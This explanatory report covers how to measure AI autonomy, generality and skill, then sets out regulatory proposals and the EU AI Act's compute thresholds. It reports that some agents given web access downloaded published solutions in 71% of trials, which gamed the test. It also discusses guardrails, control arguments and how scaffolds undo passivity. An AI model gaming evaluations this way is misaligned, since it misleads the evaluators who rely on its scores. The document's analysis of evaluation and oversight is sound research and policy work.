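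Other comparisons may have found much larger effects for two reasons. Testers sometimes connect a scaffold to a benchmark badly. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Newer models may also need less support from a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o across scaffolds, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. That comparison is imperfect because the lowest Claude score comes from the older model.

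The choice of scaffold can still have a large effect with a particular model. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode was eight to nine points behind the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of one of those scaffolds on the hard tasks. A developer couldn't tell from either result which scaffold to use with a third model.

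A single tool can also change what a test measures. When Liu and Han first gave the agents web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of trials. The test was then largely measuring search instead of software repair, so they discarded those runs and cut off network access. By contrast, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line changed Claude Opus 5's score by no more than one task out of 45.

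### Token budgets and outside help

A low token limit can make a capable agent look incompetent. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that built one of 48 simulations correctly with a limit of 115,000 output tokens. In 26 cases, it submitted the empty template because it had reached the limit before writing anything.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with inference budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a benchmark of command-line work kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide part of the progress from one generation of models to the next.

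More computation doesn't always help, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed, yet a much larger limit brought almost no improvement.

How an agent uses extra computation can matter more than the amount. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models write three answers to each programming problem and then choose one. Average success was 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt, mostly because the choosing step sometimes returned nothing. When they added a rule to the software around the models to keep the first available answer in those cases, average success was 3.6 points higher than with a single attempt, at no extra cost.

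Budget experiments are expensive, so *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends checking whether a finished run would have succeeded under a lower limit. This keeps everything else the same. But the check may underestimate how well an agent would do if given its limit, since the power-electronics agent finished in time when the scaffold displayed its remaining budget.

Outside help can be as simple as telling an agent whether each answer it submits is correct. McFadyen and colleagues ran every combination of model and benchmark with and without this feedback. Without it, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved, so it had to judge for itself when it was done. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. The researchers left out the exam's multiple-choice questions because an agent with up to 999 submissions could solve them by elimination. In a similar test, *CyberGym-E2E*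 (2026) found that feedback from a failed run raised success on cybersecurity tasks by five to seven points.

In McFadyen and colleagues' test, automatic grading provided the feedback, as a substitute for human help. A human colleague would also offer hints and would sometimes be wrong. But the test shows that a score obtained with feedback does not measure unaided ability, even if no person touches the work.

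### The model or the whole system

A test with one scaffold and one budget measures a whole system. How well it also measures the model alone depends on how consistently models rank across scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates this consistency from about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks. Its reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and measures what share of the variation relevant to a ranking comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone.

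Adding tasks won't necessarily solve this. With unlimited tasks on one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(pairing) / n)

where V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models, V(pairing) is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, testing with two scaffolds can never give a reliability above 0.67. Four scaffolds raise the limit to 0.8. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

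These results don't contradict Liu and Han's. Hardy and colleagues included web navigation and customer service, while Liu and Han mostly compared polished coding scaffolds on software repairs. Hardy and colleagues' estimates are also uncertain, because most of their benchmarks had only two scaffolds. A coding score in a well-built scaffold is probably decent evidence about the model, but a web-navigation score may reflect the combination of model and scaffold much more than the model itself.

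The right unit of evaluation also depends on the property being measured. Permitted autonomy always belongs to the whole system, because a model on its own has no permissions. Unaided ability belongs to a model with a particular scaffold and budget. Claims about a model's own skill or generality need results from several scaffolds.

The scaffold can change how general a model appears. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B solved 91% of programming problems and 9.4% of app workflows, such as tasks that involve several phone apps. When the scaffold made the model draft and compare plans first, its workflow score fell to 1.9%, largely because it failed to complete the planning stages in the required form. From that score alone, a tester could hardly tell whether the model lacked the skill or couldn't follow the format.

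### A composite score

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines autonomy and generality into one index with eight other properties: planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy about the world, and economic output.

Each axis has a score from 0 to 1, and the index is their weighted geometric mean:

Index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

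where each x is an axis score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. By default, autonomy and generality each have a tenth of the total weight.

Generality is the share of task families in which the system's average quality reaches a set standard. Autonomy is based on the number of actions the system takes without interruption, up to a cap. This is almost the opposite of Wang and colleagues' definition, because it counts uninterrupted actions whether or not they succeed. If the cap is 100, an agent that clicks the wrong button 100 times in a row without interruption gets the maximum autonomy score. Task skill has no axis of its own, but it affects several of the other axes.

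Chojecki illustrates the scale with made-up scores and tests no real systems. A simple scripted bot gets 0.98 for autonomy, 0.06 for generality and 0.13 on the index. A system that coordinates several agents gets 0.73, 0.41 and 0.59. The bot is the most autonomous of the four examples and has the lowest index. However, its 0.13 is inconsistent with the formula, because the bot scores zero for self-revision and coordination, and a zero on any axis makes the product zero.

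A single index doesn't show which property is high. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for autonomy and 0.4 for generality, another has those two scores reversed, and both score 0.6 on everything else. Both have an index of 0.6. Chojecki's optional penalty for uneven profiles lowers both to 0.49, because it depends on the lowest score and the median, whichever axes they come from. Neither number would help someone decide which system to leave unsupervised.

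The index can also make a change in permissions look like a change in ability. If a new approval rule halves a system's autonomy score, its index falls by about 7%, even though the model hasn't changed. Chojecki calls the index "composite capability", which makes this misreading more likely. A strong correlation between the axes wouldn't fix the problem, just as a general factor in benchmark scores doesn't make any particular model general.

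Minimum scores for each level of the scale recover some of the missing information. The third level, for example, requires at least 0.75 for autonomy and 0.5 for generality. Publishing all ten scores would recover more.

Chojecki's proposed "delegability frontier" is more useful for separating the properties. It plots the best quality a system can reach at each permitted amount of human intervention, so the tester sets the human involvement and measures the quality. But the method allows a different strategy at each point, so a change in quality could come from the strategy as well as from the human help.

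### A factorial test

A factorial test avoids that problem by testing the same system under every combination of the relevant conditions. McFadyen and colleagues came close when they crossed models and benchmarks with feedback, but a test of all three properties should also vary difficulty and what people do.

A hypothetical evaluation tests one model in one scaffold, with the same budget throughout, in three domains at three levels of difficulty. The agent does every task under three conditions, starting fresh each time. In the first, it works alone. In the second, a person must click "approve" before each important action, and always does. In the third, a person answers the agent's questions and corrects its mistakes. The numbers below are invented percentages of tasks completed successfully.

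| Domain | Difficulty | Alone | Approval only | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Easy | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Programming | Medium | 84 | 84 | 92 |
| Programming | Hard | 54 | 55 | 82 |
| Bookkeeping | Easy | 92 | 93 | 96 |
| Bookkeeping | Medium | 70 | 71 | 90 |
| Bookkeeping | Hard | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Contract review | Easy | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| Contract review | Medium | 40 | 41 | 42 |
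| Contract review | Hard | 15 | 15 | 17 |

The "alone" and "approval only" conditions differ only in permitted autonomy, which is what the agent may do by itself. Success differs between them by no more than one point, as expected from the separability argument. If reviewers could also reject actions, any rise in success would come from their judgment.

The "alone" column shows unaided ability. With a standard of 80%, the agent can handle medium programming tasks and easy bookkeeping by itself, but no level of contract review. Task skill is the result for one kind of task under stated conditions, such as 84% on medium programming. To compare two models' skill, the tester would change only the model and keep the domain, difficulty and human involvement the same.

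To measure generality, the tester holds difficulty and human involvement fixed and counts the domains in which the agent meets the standard. At medium difficulty, the agent passes in one domain when working alone and in two with help. Medium contract tasks must be about as hard as medium programming tasks, or the count will reflect the choice of tasks.

Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Human help adds 50 points on hard bookkeeping but only four on easy bookkeeping. Part of that gap arises because the easy score starts at 92% and can't rise by more than eight points. Comparing the odds of success is fairer. Help roughly doubles the odds on easy bookkeeping and multiplies them by about nine on hard bookkeeping, so the eight-point limit doesn't fully explain the interaction in these numbers.

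Help adds an average of 13 points across the table, but the gain in each domain is not close to that average. In bookkeeping, the agent may lack a few facts or decisions that a person can supply. In contract review, help barely raises the score, so the agent probably can't do the work even with good answers to its questions. An employer might reasonably use the agent for bookkeeping with a supervisor and not use it for contracts at all.

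The 80% success rate on hard bookkeeping could also mean that the person helping the agent did most of the work. Testers should record how many minutes of help the agent got on each task, then give another person the same amount of time to try the task without the agent. If that person succeeds almost as often, the agent added little.

With 45 tasks for each combination of domain and difficulty, such a test has 405 tasks and needs 1,215 runs. Liu and Han calculated that 45 tasks detect a 13-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time, while 445 tasks detect a five-point difference four times in five. If results vary about as much here, the full set is large enough to detect a modest overall effect of approval, but a single row can detect only large effects. A second scaffold would double the number of runs, but without one the results apply only to this model in this scaffold.

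## Proposals and rules that limit the three properties

Lawmakers who want to limit dangerous AI systems need a threshold that each system is clearly above or below. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes one based on whether a system is high in autonomy, generality and intelligence at the same time. In this section, generality means the range of tasks a system can do or learn. The European Union's AI Act also refers to autonomy and generality, but in practice it relies mostly on how much computation was used to train a model.

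### Aguirre's argument

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. He reads the letters A-G-I as "autonomous general intelligence", where intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, or roughly task skill. Powerful AI that stays outside this combination is "Tool AI", and he wants the law to favor it. His case depends on four claims:

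1. The most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.
2. Systems that lack at least one of the three can provide most of what people want from AI.
3. Developers can build powerful systems that lack one of the three, and regulators can recognize them.
4. Liability and licensing can steer developers toward those systems.

Aguirre considers the combination of autonomy, generality and task skill dangerous because it makes people so effective and would let AI replace them wholesale. A chess program can't use its skill on anything else, and a chatbot that only answers questions needs someone to carry out its advice. His argument supports extra rules for systems that combine all three properties, but systems without all three can also be dangerous. He would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive, and he compares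 AI tools to a chainsaw, which is safer to own than a pet tiger but can still kill someone.

There is good evidence that restricted systems can be useful. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its task and used about a 100,000th of the computation that went into GPT-4. Aguirre argues that medical researchers and chemists need powerful tools more than artificial colleagues, though he concedes that some cures would take longer to arrive. That delay may be longer than it seemed in early 2025, since Claude Fable 5.2, which formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is a general model that can work as an agent. Some tasks that look narrow also require broad knowledge. Aguirre's example is driving, which requires a lot of knowledge about the world to do reliably enough.

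The weakest claim is that developers can keep one property low. Aguirre admits in a footnote that pushing hard on any of the three tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. A regulator would still have to decide how much planning ability is too much.

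### What counts as high

Aguirre defines a "strong" level of each property and gives examples. He also defines the lack of each property for his "safe harbors", which are exemptions from the strictest liability.

| Property | "Strong" means | Strong | Not strong | Safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can do many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers | "Passive": very limited ability to do this, even after modest modification |
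| Generality | Wide scope, including tasks it was not trained for, and significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators | "Narrow": a fixed and quite limited set of tasks it was built for |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts on its best tasks, and a general model must do so across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri | "Weak": roughly, below human experts at its intended tasks |

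None of these definitions contains a number, so someone would have to choose a limit. The definition of autonomy concerns what a system can do unaided more than what it is permitted to do. Requiring a click before each action wouldn't make an agent passive, because a user could easily remove that step. A regulator might set the limit at a time horizon of four hours on METR's tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 includes four hours, so the test couldn't show whether that model was over the limit. A time horizon would also miss the trading bot, which makes many quick decisions and never does one long task.

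A generality rating depends on whether it applies to a learning method or to a trained system. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, used one general method to learn Go, chess, shogi and dozens of video games without knowing the rules in advance. However, its developers trained a separate network for each game, and each network can play only that game. There is also a gap between the definitions of "narrow" and "strongly general", and a medical assistant that reads scans, writes letters and schedules appointments may fall into it.

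The two definitions of intelligence can conflict. A model sold for customer service may be worse than human staff at that job but better than experts at finding security flaws. It would be "weak" under the definition based on its intended task but "strong" under the one based on its best performance. A developer could exploit the first definition by choosing a modest official purpose, so the second is safer. But applying it would require testers to search for abilities the developer never advertised.

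These choices determine how the law would treat leading products. Fable 5.2 is strong in autonomy and generality under almost any interpretation. Its best results are better than most experts could achieve, but it did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. A regulator who thought its expert performance was broad enough would put it in the tier for AGI. That tier starts well below "full" AGI, which Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines as doing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts.

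Aguirre divides the work of measurement among several groups. Companies, non-profits and government agencies would develop standards that define the terms. The developer would then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. An agency, or an auditor accredited by the agency, would approve the safety case. Courts would decide cases where nobody had claimed a safe harbor in advance. Companies would benefit from loose definitions, so their part in writing the standards is a weakness of the proposal.

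### Tiers, liability and limits on computation

The rules are stricter for systems that are strong in more of the three properties. The highest tier also depends on computation, which Aguirre measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
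| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
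| RT-4 | Also above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | A ban until an international agreement lifts the limit | The same ban |

Aguirre rates MuZero as strong in generality and intelligence, so it would need registration, a safety case and audits, although it only plays games. Counting strong properties doesn't distinguish a harmless system from a dangerous one with the same profile, which is why Aguirre adds exceptions such as the one for virology.

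Liability could take effect sooner than regulation by new agencies, which take years to set up. Under fault-based rules in the United States, a victim generally has to show that a company was careless, while strict liability requires only that the product caused the harm. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties. Every company responsible would share the liability, and executives would be personally liable in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct.

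Suppose a company expects that its agent has a 1% chance per year of causing $10 billion of harm, and that victims could prove fault in one in five cases. The expected cost is $20 million a year under fault-based rules and $100 million under strict liability. If making the agent autonomous adds $50 million a year in profit, the company will do it under fault-based rules but not under strict liability. Liability is a weaker deterrent against the worst disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Aguirre agrees that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and wants to use licensing for those instead.

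Computation is the only part of the scheme with numerical limits. A developer could also claim a safe harbor with only a credible estimate that its computation is at most a tenth of the highest tier's limits. But the same amount of computation produces more ability every year. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that rate applied to the most capable models, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^26 in about two and a half years. Aguirre accepts that lawmakers may have to lower the limits or eventually regulate abilities directly.

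### Two designs that give up different things

The idea of Tool AI is older than Aguirre's essay. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the term in 2012 for software that works like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to the user. Later proposals describe in more detail which properties a powerful system would not need.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task with bounded resources and time. A translation service, for example, receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Other services design, train and test new ones, so the collection can produce a service for an unfamiliar task. Drexler argues that such a collection could do everything people want from AGI without any single agent that pursues long-term goals.

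Drexler limits a service's task more than its knowledge. A translation service, for example, could have the broad knowledge it needs to translate well, including some knowledge of law, cooking and football. His proposal is therefore compatible with using one large language model for many bounded jobs, which is closer to how companies now use AI than a collection of separate specialists would be. However, such a model would not be narrow in Aguirre's sense, because the restriction would be on how people use it.

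In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose giving up agency, which they analyze as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence and have as little of the other two as possible. One part would build theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Developers would train it to estimate what is true, without rewarding it for bringing about any outcome.

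A Scientist AI could be extremely general and skilled, so a safe harbor would depend on whether it counts as passive. Aguirre approves of passive oracles, but his definition requires a system to remain limited "even under modest modification". A user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carry out each answer automatically. If a short program can do this, the system may not count as passive, even though its designers removed its goals. It could still qualify under Aguirre's separate safe harbor for systems guaranteed to be safe and controllable.

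Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for an agent. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, and software would block any action whose probability is above a set limit. The agent and guardrail then need testing together over a long run, because testing the guardrail on single actions could make the combination look much safer than it is. If the limit is 0.1% and the agent takes 10,000 permitted actions, each with a 0.05% chance of harm, about five will probably be harmful.

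### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. People are slow, so a company that keeps them involved in its AI's decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because learning and thinking involve choices, such as which data to collect and which calculation to try next, and an agent can make and learn from those choices without waiting for a person.

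The economic pressure against approving each action comes from the human time it takes. If a job takes 1,000 actions and a person spends 12 seconds approving each, approval takes three hours and 20 minutes. A competitor whose staff spend 20 minutes checking only the finished work needs a tenth of that time. Claude Code's users may have responded to this kind of pressure when they approved nearly every permission request or switched off the checks, though they still rejected many of its plans.

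Aguirre's best reply is that the law can change which choice is profitable. Strict liability makes autonomy more expensive for every company under the same law, so a cautious company is less likely to lose business to a reckless one. This works only if competitors in other countries face similar rules.

Liability does not address Branwen's point about intelligence, but separating actions that help a system think from actions that affect the world partly does. An oracle could choose its own calculations and run code on an isolated computer, then give a person its answer. It would keep some of an agent's advantages, but it couldn't run experiments or learn from their results without help. The separation also depends on the computer staying isolated.

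In these cases, evaluators need to measure the tool and its user together. Two offices might use the same tool, which recommends every step. If people in one office read the recommendations and people in the other accept them automatically, the second office in effect has an agent. A rating of the software alone would not show this difference.

### Adding a scaffold to a passive model

Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold* lists agency among the abilities in which mid-2024 models performed below human experts. It also says that wrappers, another name for scaffolds, can turn language models into agents. Aguirre estimated a 90% chance of reaching human-level agency by adding known techniques, compared with 5% by building larger models alone.

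This is a problem for any rule that treats passivity as a feature of a model. The "modest modification" wording deals with it by counting what the model could do in a scaffold that someone else might add. A regulator would therefore test the model in several good scaffolds and use the best result. The drawback is that few skilled, general models would still qualify as passive. GPT-4 qualified when Aguirre wrote, mainly because it was unreliable at long tasks, but models have become much more reliable since.

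A company that runs a model on its own computers can forbid scaffolds or watch for them. The relevant system is then the whole service, including its monitoring, and the restriction lasts only as long as the company keeps control of the model. If anyone can download the model, the company has no such control. Aguirre would assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and that closed models will spread unless there is very strong assurance that they will stay secure.

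### Joining narrow systems

Several narrow systems can be general when combined. For example, one might search the scientific literature while others design molecules, order materials and control laboratory equipment. Each could qualify for Aguirre's safe harbor, even though together they could run a research project.

Aguirre knows about this possibility and welcomes some forms of it. He cites Drexler's services as a way to build systems in which only the whole is highly general and capable, and people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. Whether people can actually do this depends on how the parts communicate and how quickly they act.

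The component that decides what to do next matters most. If a chemist chooses which molecule design to order, a person still directs the work, and separate ratings of the components are reasonably informative. If a language model chooses, it supplies both the generality and the autonomy. A practical rule would be to test the combination whenever software decides which component acts next. The combination isn't always more capable, because it can fail when one component misreads another's output, but separate tests would miss those failures too.

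Aguirre's method of counting computation already applies to combined systems. He counts every computation that could have affected an output, including the training of all the networks involved, and stops only where a person has made a significant change. But he doesn't specify in his liability rules whether a component keeps its safe harbor after a customer combines it with others, so each supplier could argue that its own product was narrow.

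### Autonomy and generality in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems and another for the general-purpose models they may use. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the same site's *AI Act Documents*, this means some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. The explanation therefore combines how much autonomy a system is permitted with what it can do unaided.

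The Act does not define the levels of autonomy, and this part of the definition only helps determine which products are AI systems. Because a thermostat also has some independence from people, other parts of the definition are needed to separate AI from simpler machines, such as the requirement that a system infer from its input how to produce outputs.

Generality has a more important role. A general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The word "competently" adds a task skill requirement, so a model that did everything badly might not qualify. While lawmakers were negotiating the Act, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined four approaches to "distinct tasks", which they called quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. The quantity approach requires counting tasks, which again raises the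 problem of deciding when two tasks are different.

### Training computation as a stand-in for generality

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) initially avoid counting tasks. The Commission considers it impractical to list the tasks a general-purpose model must do, and wants a test that companies can easily apply. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

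Its reason for using computation is that the total reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. For many language models, the guidelines approximate it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

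The choice of output types reflects the view that language supports an especially wide range of abilities, since a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its own examples show why:

| Model | Computation | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
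| Speech transcription | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if it can do only a narrow set of tasks |
| Music from text prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, on the same condition |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, on the same condition |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No, because of its output | No |
| Weather modeling | 10^24 FLOP | No, because of its output | No |
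| Language model with a limited range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |

The large but narrow models all used ten times the threshold amount of computation. The chess program would count as general-purpose if computation were the only test, and only the rule about outputs excludes it. That rule doesn't exclude the transcription model, because the model produces text. The Commission also treats the image-sharpening model as meeting the criterion, even though the criterion refers to generating images from text.

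Under the guidelines, a model above the threshold is therefore not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, and a model below it can be general-purpose if it is general enough. Anyone who claims either exception still has to decide what counts as a wide range of distinct tasks.

The examples are inconsistent on this point. The Commission says image generators can be general-purpose because they produce a wide range of visual outputs, but it says a music generator may be narrow, although music varies widely too. One could say that each performs a single task, turning a description into a picture or a song. Aguirre lists image generators among the systems that are not strongly general, so the same product could count as general-purpose for the Commission but narrow under his proposal.

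The threshold also classifies some models oddly. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its training used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on much more data, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so it is above the threshold. Yet a recital in the Act says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The additional data may well have made the smaller model better, but neither its parameter count nor its training compute shows how many tasks it can do.

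Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of its smaller reference models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research. So the change was about which developers the law should cover, rather than new evidence on how generality depends on computation. The guidelines leave open the use of benchmarks later. These could be based on the study for the Commission's research center that rated models across four domains, though a benchmark would again require choosing tasks and weights.

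### Scaffolds and combinations under the guidelines

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. A scaffold uses no training computation, so putting a chatbot's model in a loop with a web browser and a company's email account could greatly increase its autonomy without reaching this threshold. The original provider still has duties if its model is among the most advanced, but may not know what its customers have built.

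When a developer merges the weights, or learned numbers, of several models into one, the European Commission counts the training computation of all of them. Five models of 4 × 10^22 FLOP each would together reach 2 × 10^23 and exceed the threshold. If the same five models only exchange messages, each appears to be counted separately, although the group could be just as general in use as the merged model.

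Aguirre and the Commission count computation differently for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 2 × 10^24 on the smaller one, including the computation for generating the outputs. Aguirre would count both amounts, while the Commission counts only the second, so his total is about 250 times higher. His total better reflects where the smaller model's ability came from, but the developer may not know it if another company trained the large model.

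### Systemic risk and Annex XIII

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest this with benchmark results or other evidence, but it has the burden of proof. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because it holds that the model still poses risks that the provider must manage. Adding an approval step therefore doesn't exempt a company from the stricter duties, and under Aguirre's definition it doesn't make an agent passive either.

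High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as AI improves, so a provider could argue that last year's leading model no longer qualifies, even though it can do as much harm as before. This makes the standard a poor measure of danger, although it keeps the rules focused on the models whose risks people understand least.

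The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, its adaptability to new tasks, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. Other criteria concern its size, training data, computation and number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 business users but gives no figure for autonomy or number of tasks.

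A model's level of autonomy is also unclear, since a model on its own has no permissions. The most sensible reading is what the model can do without help in a good scaffold, which would also take account of its tools. Autonomy would then be one consideration among many. Unlike Aguirre's proposal, the Act has no general exemption for passive models, and a model above 10^25 FLOP faces the same presumption whether it is used in a chatbot or an agent.

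Aguirre criticizes the Act for not treating AGI as an unacceptable risk and not preventing its development, which is a disagreement about what the law should do. He also thinks enforcement against American companies is weak, though it had not begun when he wrote.

### Enforcement as of December 2026

Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

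EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, still describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

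The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response. Uuk (2026) also reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its work.

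The Commission has limited staff to measure models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter summarized by Uuk, signatories including three civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including figures for computation and evaluation results. Records of hardware use can help check how much computation went into a model, but they can't show whether it is narrow or passive.

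## Evidence that a restricted system lacks an ability

A company that says its system is safe because the system is narrow or passive usually has to defend one of three claims about a harmful action, such as breaking into a hospital's network.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't do it | Failures in relevant tests, under conditions that bring out its best performance | Someone finds a better scaffold, trains the model further or gives it more computation |
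| The system isn't permitted to do it | Proof that the limits work, even when the system or a user tries to get around them | Someone changes a setting, makes a mistake or copies the model |
| Nobody trained the system to do it | Complete records of its training | The system learns the skill from related material or from documents a user supplies |

These claims are easy to confuse. A chatbot that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so if Fable declines a hacking job that Mythos would do for an approved customer, the reason can't be a lack of ability. The claim about training is the weakest of the three because it can be true and still offer little protection. Training a model in programming and network administration for honest purposes also gives it much of the knowledge an intruder needs.

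### The inability argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted them in 1965, and stresses that engineers must maintain a safety case until they retire the system.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that the measures around the system prevent it from causing one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause great harm but claims that it will behave well, and in a deference argument, the developer relies on credible AI advisers that vouch for the system. The paper orders these arguments by how powerful the AI is, with inability arguments for the weakest systems.

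An inability argument is attractive because nobody has to predict what the system will choose to do. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires certain abilities.
2. A system with those abilities would pass certain tests.
3. The testers got about the best performance from the system that anyone could get in use.
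4. The system failed the tests.

If all four are true, the system can't cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) applies this structure to cyberattacks. It starts with risk models, which describe how an attack could happen, and derives "proxy tasks" that stand in for the abilities the attack requires. It then defines the test settings and connects the results to the main claim.

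Suppose the risk is that a criminal with little training will use a model to break into a hospital's computer network. A proxy task might be to take over a practice network. The test should include a person, as the risk model does, because a model that fails alone may succeed when someone supplies missing information or restarts it after a mistake.

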